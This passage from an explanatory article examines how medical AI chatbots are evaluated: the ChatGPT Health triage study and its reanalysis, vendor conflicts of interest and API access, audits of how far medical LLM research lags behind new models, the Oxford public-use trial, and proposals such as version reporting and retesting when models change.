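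The same article reports that NewYork-Presbyterian would make OpenEvidence available across all its hospitals. The hospital group probably negotiated the deal before the paper came out, so the purchase is weak evidence of whether its managers found the study convincing. Still, a prominent negative result didn't stop the rollout. Palmer and Spichak, writing almost seven weeks after publication, describe no hospital that dropped either product, no specialty society that took a position, and no action by the journal on the retraction demand. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that benchmarks don't really play a role among doctors.

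Some companies later made their tools easier for researchers to test. The NYU team had typed every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand because neither company offered an API, which lets one program query another. The NOHARM researchers faced the same obstacle until they published their scoring guide, code and sample cases to show that they weren't trying to trick anyone. OpenEvidence, Doximity and two smaller companies then took part through APIs.

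### ChatGPT Health and four emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a February study as the product's first independent safety evaluation. For the study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and asked the chatbot how urgently each patient needed care. TechBriefly (2026) reports that three physicians had set the correct level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies, so the societies' work indirectly became the standard for judging a consumer product.

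The researchers ran each case in 16 versions and got 960 answers in all. The versions changed the patient's race or sex, for example, or added an obstacle such as having no insurance. In some, friends or relatives played down the symptoms, which shifted the chatbot's advice in borderline cases.

ChatGPT Health rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions. But according to the abstract quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026), it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Medical Economics reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes recognized the warning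 signs in its explanations even when it advised waiting.

The 52 percent figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, far fewer than the headlines suggested. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data that Ramaswamy's team had released and reported, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in those four. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, and each pair gave the patient's story once with test results and once without. The 52 percent therefore doesn't include the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled well.

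The chatbot gave 64 answers to the four cases, and 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough. These were 28 of the 32 answers on asthma (88 percent) and 5 of the 32 on ketoacidosis (16 percent). The average of the two rates is almost useless for judging how the chatbot would handle another emergency, such as chest pain. The 64 answers also provide much less information than answers about 64 separate patients would, because the 16 versions of each case share most of their facts.

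### OpenAI's reply and a partial retest

OpenAI had said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment," as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. That statement doesn't answer the study, because deciding whether to go to the emergency department is neither diagnosis nor treatment, and people would naturally ask a health chatbot about it.

A member of OpenAI's health team gave a better reply in a post on X that Kucharski quotes. The researchers had made the chatbot pick one of four letters after a single message and barred it from asking questions. When OpenAI reran the cases without those limits, the model asked for more information in over 80 percent of the apparent failures. This shows that the test prevented normal behavior. But the post does not report what the model finally recommended, so it does not show whether the model would give the right advice once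 the patient replied.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, at Macquarie University in Sydney, could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They gave the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead. With the original wording and format, the six averaged 81.8 percent correct, and ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0 percent on the same versions of the cases. The researchers then varied the format. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers that they scored as not urgent enough changed a great deal:

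| | Model picks a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

When the tested models were given the patient's wording and could answer freely, two LLMs scored every one of these apparent failures as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models had mostly told patients to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The two LLMs had to reduce each conditional plan to one letter, and they chose the letter for the less urgent option.

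An earlier version of the preprint argued that letting models talk naturally restores their performance, and Kucharski quotes that conclusion. The new version withdraws the general claim because free answers scored slightly worse than letter answers across the 60 cases. The physician who audited the results also disagreed with the original answer key on asthma, doubting that a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to the emergency department. One physician's view doesn't overturn that of the three who set the key, and caution is sensible because an asthma attack can worsen quickly.

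After the retest, the 52 percent figure cannot be used as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The retest does not show that the product is safe, because no one in this exchange independently retested the product itself. Its five weak answers on ketoacidosis remain a concern, since the six other models chose the emergency department for those patients every time they had to pick a letter. A scripted conversation, in which the patient answers the chatbot's questions, would test the product more fairly, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment.

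In the reply that Kucharski quotes, OpenAI defends the product and mentions no change to it. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), a specialty society, published an article about the findings. The article could lead family doctors to ask patients whether they consult a chatbot before coming in, but it has less force than a guideline or a position statement.

Ramaswamy's team released its cases and the chatbot's answers, so critics could work out what the 52 percent figure meant. Nobody outside NYU can examine the 100 clinician questions in the same way, and how representative they were is still disputed.

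### Interests that disclosure misses

Peer review did least to settle one part of the dispute, OpenEvidence's accusation of a conflict of interest. The company said that the NYU authors had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests as the institution and journal required. The two reviewers commented at length on OpenAI's interest in HealthBench but did not ask about the authors' own interests. Journals depend on authors to declare such interests, as they do with AI use, and an editor cannot easily find out what a hospital plans to build.

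The paper was submitted six months before publication, but that date doesn't help without the date of the request. Oermann's laboratory had openly published a language model for hospitals in 2023, and the revised paper cites it. A result that favors general models would do little for a specialized hospital model, though it would reflect well on the GPT-based chatbot that NYU gives its clinicians. A plain statement about both the model and the chatbot would have served readers better, whether or not the rules required one.

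Feng and colleagues were more explicit, disclosing that OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the raters, and that Feng analyzed the data without knowing which product was which. They also state, accurately, that no author is affiliated with the company, but its three named contacts, who helped plan the data collection, are not listed as authors. They don't disclose whether OpenEvidence could have stopped publication if its product had lost. The company approached the researchers on June 15, by Palmer's account, and began emailing physicians on June 16, leaving the outside researchers little time to question the plan.

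Institutional ties are harder to avoid. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence also works with Mount Sinai, so the institution that ran the ChatGPT Health study has ties to another medical AI company. Nothing suggests that this affected the triage study. Most large hospitals now buy or build such tools, and disqualifying their researchers would leave few people able to test the tools.

Vendors also influence results by deciding who may test their products at scale. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would grant API access case by case, and only if it could give researchers notes on how to do the work properly. Doximity said it would be selective. UpToDate's owner says it carefully evaluates each request. UpToDate was not part of the July comparison.

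## Whether evidence and guidance keep up with new models

The NYU comparison of medical chatbots appeared at least four months after its last tests, and Prasad concluded that academic medicine is too slow to study these products. Four months is fast for this field. A 2026 audit of the literature found that the typical medical paper on an LLM tested a model more than a year old, and that a newer model had nearly always come out before the paper did.

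### How far behind medical research runs

Evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study tested and the study's publication. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured it in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They collected 11,628 records on LLMs in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026, used a program to find model names in the titles and abstracts, and were able to calculate a lag for 5,775. The average lag rose from 4.0 months at the start of 2023 to 18.2 months in the spring of 2026.

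Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no paper from 2023 could have tested a two-year-old version of it. Once a developer stops updating a family of models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, the newest version in that family that researchers can test keeps getting older.

To find out how far researchers had counteracted this drift, Bin Tareaf and colleagues built a comparison case. The average lag in any quarter is a weighted sum over model families:

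average lag = sum of (family's share of papers × average lag of papers on that family)

They kept each family's share as it was in 2023 and let its lag change as it really did. The average then rose by 0.753 quarters per quarter. That is less than one because developers went on updating some of the families, such as GPT-4. The actual rise was 0.329 per quarter. Over the 13 quarters of the study, the two slopes add up to rises of about 9.8 and 4.3 quarters. By moving to newer models, researchers avoided about 5.5 of the 9.8 quarters, or 56 percent:

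1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 0.56

The uncertainty runs from 50 to 65 percent. Researchers would have needed 100 percent to stop the lag from growing.

The 56 percent figure measures how readily researchers switch models, so a literature could score well on it and still be badly out of date. The eighteen-month figure matters more to a physician, and even that is generous, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues assume that a study whose abstract says "GPT-4" used the newest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out. When they assumed the oldest release instead, the slope doubled to 0.673.

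### Why randomized trials test older models

Randomized trials, the most trusted kind of study, lagged further behind new models than other studies that collected new data. The median trial tested a model that had been out for 21 months when the trial was published, compared with three months for the median preprint. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62 percent tested one from a family with no new release since the start of 2024, compared with 16 percent of preprints.

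Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag mainly because researchers choose old models, not because trials take a long time. They base this on the 22 trials of model families still in development, which had the same lag as other kinds of study. But their dating rule makes this result nearly inevitable. A trial that ran GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 gets the date of the newest GPT-4 release in 2025, so the measured lag omits the two years the trial took.

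The 62 percent figure has the same problem. GPT-3.5 was the model behind free ChatGPT in 2023, so a trial that began with it that year used a current model, but it counts as a trial of a discontinued family if it took two years to report. The audit also groups papers that mention only "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so a trial that used ChatGPT with GPT-4o would count as out of date if its abstract didn't name the model. Old models are clearly common in trials, but these figures can't show whether the cause is slow research or poor choice of model.

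### Distance from the best model

A model's age is a crude measure of how outdated its results are, since two models released on the same day can differ greatly in ability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured ability instead. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, and used an LLM to identify 18,574 papers that evaluated LLMs, about a third of them in medicine.

They measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model on the market at the time of the test. For example, a team that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best available model scored 149.9, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, would have a gap of 7.9 points.

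The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when each team ran its tests. Only 18 percent of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date, or 28 percent in medicine. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among 746 papers with a stated date, it was 3.52, but teams that record their dates may also choose their models more carefully, so that figure may not hold for the others. It's safe to say that most papers test models well short of the best, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

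Physicians and patients may not use the best model on the market. Many people use a free chatbot, and a hospital product may run on a cheaper model. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a second comparison with affordable models but lacked the historical prices to do it.

Gringras and Salahshoor also decline to say how much of the gap comes from peer review and how much from the choice of model. Changing the assumed test date also changes which papers they can include, so comparing the results would not separate the two causes. They do measure one kind of choice. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a weaker model although a stronger one from the same family was already out, and the median shortfall was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these cases pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart, the limit for inclusion. When they used OpenAI's own date for GPT-4,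 the median dropped to 8.54.

### What happens before submission

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026, most of them on health, that compared LLMs with one another or with a set standard. The newest model in each had been out for a median of 474 days at publication. Journal articles often print the date the journal received the manuscript, so this delay can be divided into the time before and after submission.

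Gabashvili found that, in 545 journal articles with usable dates, the tested model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of these articles, 494 appeared after the developer had released a successor to the tested model. The successor was already out when the journal received 398 (81 percent) of those manuscripts, so even instant review and publication would have put only about one in five ahead of the successor's release.

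Peer review probably causes more delay than this suggests, because the printed submission date comes from the journal that accepted the paper. If two other journals rejected it first, the months they took count as time before submission. That period also includes ethics approval, the experiment and the writing, so choosing an old model can't explain all of it.

Gabashvili also reports that Kim, Landman and Sundaram examined 5,343 medical papers for the *Journal of Endourology*. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94 percent of the papers. Gabashvili's own health papers had the same median.

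| Audit | Papers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records with a datable model | Time from the model family's newest release to publication | Average of 18 months in spring 2026 |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 comparisons of LLMs, mostly in health | Time from the tested model's release to publication | Median of 15.6 months |
| Kim, Landman and Sundaram | 5,343 medical papers | Age of the newest tested model at publication | Median of 14.2 months |
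| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 papers with a scored model, all fields | Points behind the best model at the time of testing | Median of 10.45 points |

The three audits that measure the lag in time agree closely on its length, although they dated models differently. They disagree about the trend. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found the lag still growing, while Gabashvili's median fell from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026. Both can be right, because a few papers on very old models raise an average much more than a median. In Gabashvili's data, the tenth of papers with the oldest models tested models at least 996 days old in 2025 and 1,295 days old in 2026. Gabashvili also took nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers from earlier reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers from new searches, so year-to-year changes partly reflect the change in method.

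Even if the lag stays steady, papers can miss more releases when developers release models faster. The share of Gabashvili's papers that appeared after the release of a successor to the model they tested rose from 69 percent in 2023 to 97 percent in 2026. A successor doesn't make the older result wrong, and it may not be any better at the task the paper tested.

### The Oxford trial of chatbots for the public

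A trial led by the University of Oxford shows how these delays affect what readers learn. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name possible causes and choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

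When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, worse than the group without a chatbot. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as that group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
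| August 21 – October 14, 2024 | Participants use the chatbots |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| February 9, 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the trial |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

GPT-4o was three months old when the trial began, so the team had not chosen an outdated model. Almost all of the delay came afterward, in the nearly sixteen months between the last participant and the journal article. Eleven days before publication, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Researchers were slower to leave it. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o was still the best model used in more of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor studied than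 any other model was.

Developers could still build products with GPT-4o after ChatGPT stopped offering it, so a health app that ran on GPT-4o in the spring of 2026 was using a model from the trial.

### Does the result still hold?

One response to the trial is that it describes products nobody uses. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used it as the leading example of research that is out of date when published, citing the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who had pointed out which three models it tested. The university's publicity made the trial easier to criticize. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician," but the trial can't support a statement about AI in general. Such statements are common. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that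 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or LLMs as a class instead of the models tested.

The trial deserves to be taken seriously because the models' medical knowledge wasn't the main problem. When GPT-4o had the whole scenario, it named a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of attempts, so a model with more knowledge could hardly improve on that. But in conversations with users, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only about two thirds of the time, often because the user had left something out. In a sample of 30, 16 users began with only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and the conditions users listed in the end were correct only slightly more often.

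Trials of physicians suggest the same. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 in 2026 scored below leading models working alone, as physicians who used GPT-4 had more than two years earlier. The problem has therefore lasted through several generations of models, at least among physicians.

Developers can change how a chatbot converses as well as what it knows. Some of the failures clearly came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was sent to emergency care. A newer chatbot that gave consistent answers, asked about missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation could avoid many of these failures. In its reply to the ChatGPT Health study, OpenAI said its newer model often asks for more information when allowed to, which suggests movement in that direction. Bean and colleagues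 say it is unclear whether real users will benefit from the gains in newer models.

The trial's percentages shouldn't be quoted as the performance of current chatbots, but its evidence against testing chatbots without people should last longer. The models' scores on licensing-exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Simulated patients, played by an LLM, named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. A company that says its new model has fixed the problem would have to show it by testing the model with people.

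It is also unclear whether testing old models has made the literature too pessimistic. If it had, papers with negative conclusions would probably have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap did not differ significantly between the two groups. The negative results might still not hold up if retested on newer models, but this finding counts against dismissing them more readily than the positive ones.

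Prasad, who complains that journals are slow, also doesn't say who would do the testing instead. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that without independent research, the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Even a late test by outsiders gives the public an independent check that a vendor's faster test doesn't.

### How often the rules change

Journals and societies revise their guidance even more slowly than researchers publish.

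| Body | When it issued or revised rules on generative AI | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | 2023, January 2024, January 2026 | 24 months |
| ACP (date of approval) | February 2024, April 2026 | 26 months |
| AMA | November 2023, November 2024, June 2026, October 2026 | 19 months |
| OpenAI, main ChatGPT model | August, November and December 2025 | 3 months |

The OpenAI row covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 as the company's most popular model by January. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, about four months after its release. The ACP also took about four months to publish its second paper on AI after its Regents approved it.

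Most guidance doesn't need to change with every model. The rule that AI can't be an author is based on accountability, and the AMA's instruction to record AI use in the chart applies to any model. Frequent revision would also make the rules harder to follow, and authors already struggle with the current ones.

Guidance goes out of date when a new feature or kind of product appears. The TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist appeared as a preprint in July 2024. By the time *Nature Medicine* published it in January 2025, OpenAI had released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers have since let users turn this reasoning on or off, which can change the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor note that TRIPOD-LLM and the other medical checklists they reviewed don't cover such settings. They could read 524 papers on models with this ability in full, and only 21 percent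 of those reported whether it was on.

Agentic AI is a larger change, and guidance has outpaced the evidence. The AMA issued a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 678 records on agentic clinical systems up to June 2026, the fastest-growing subject in their audit, but only seven were trials or observational studies. Revising the framework every six months would not help much while there is so little evidence to base it on.

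### Ways to keep evidence current

The easiest remedy is for journals to require authors to state the model version and the date of testing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomized trials specified the version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so their conclusion that nobody can trace those results to a particular model is too strong. In an earlier check of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor summarize, 97 percent gave the version somewhere in the text, but only 51 percent gave the date of testing. Without the date, readers can't tell whether the team tested an old model or waited a long time to publish.

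Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of AI the conclusions are meant to cover, and whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. A missing version or date is obvious from the manuscript, unlike most omissions in disclosures about AI use, so an editor could return the paper without investigating.

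Researchers could also publish results in versions. Wei (2025) tested five models on 150 questions in late 2023 for *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, which appeared in January 2025. By then Google had renamed one of the models, Bard. Wei lists the delay as a limitation and proposes an online database to keep the scores up to date. Gabashvili suggests releasing the protocol, code, model identifiers and outputs before formal publication.

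Results released before peer review can lack important evidence. The NYU study gained its main evidence, the physicians' ratings, only through peer review. Readers of a result with several versions would need to know which one had passed review. Continual updating also works best for multiple-choice tests that a computer can score, but those tests predicted least about how people fared in the Oxford trial.

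Repeating a trial with people needn't be expensive once the materials exist. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in eight weeks. Doctors have already written the scenarios and agreed on the answers, so a new team could run the same trial every year with the chatbots people are using at the time. Staff time and analysis would cost more than paying participants. But Bean and colleagues have published the full scenarios, so new models may have been trained on them, and a long-running series would need new, private scenarios.

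Clinical trials take too long to repeat for each new model release. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest testing a service, such as a tool that comments on a clinician's notes, and treating the model as a replaceable part of it. Researchers would fix the service's purpose, its instructions and the patient outcomes they would measure in advance. They would also set a test that any new model had to pass before replacing the old one. Patients would be randomly assigned to care with or without the tool throughout the trial, so that each model had its own comparison group.

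This design tests whether the service helps patients while its model keeps improving, which is close to what a hospital wants to know. It gives less information about any single model. If a trial's patients were divided equally among three models, the margin of error for each would be about 1.7 times as wide as for the whole trial. If one model were harmful and the other two were good, the overall result could also hide the harm. Even the Penda trial, which had 9,691 patients and used one model, was too small to settle whether its tool reduced treatment failures.

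Hospitals can also retest a product whenever its model changes. The AMA wants the law to require this of insurers but does not ask for the same rule for physicians' own tools. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to announce a new model in advance and keep the old one running until the hospital has tested both on the same private set of questions.

Testing a chatbot whenever it changes catches problems before they reach many patients, whereas a yearly audit could miss them for months. But this depends on the vendor to announce changes. A new set of instructions can alter a chatbot's answers as much as a new model can, and the vendor may not think it is worth mentioning. Yearly audits therefore remain useful, because a hospital can run them without any information from the vendor.
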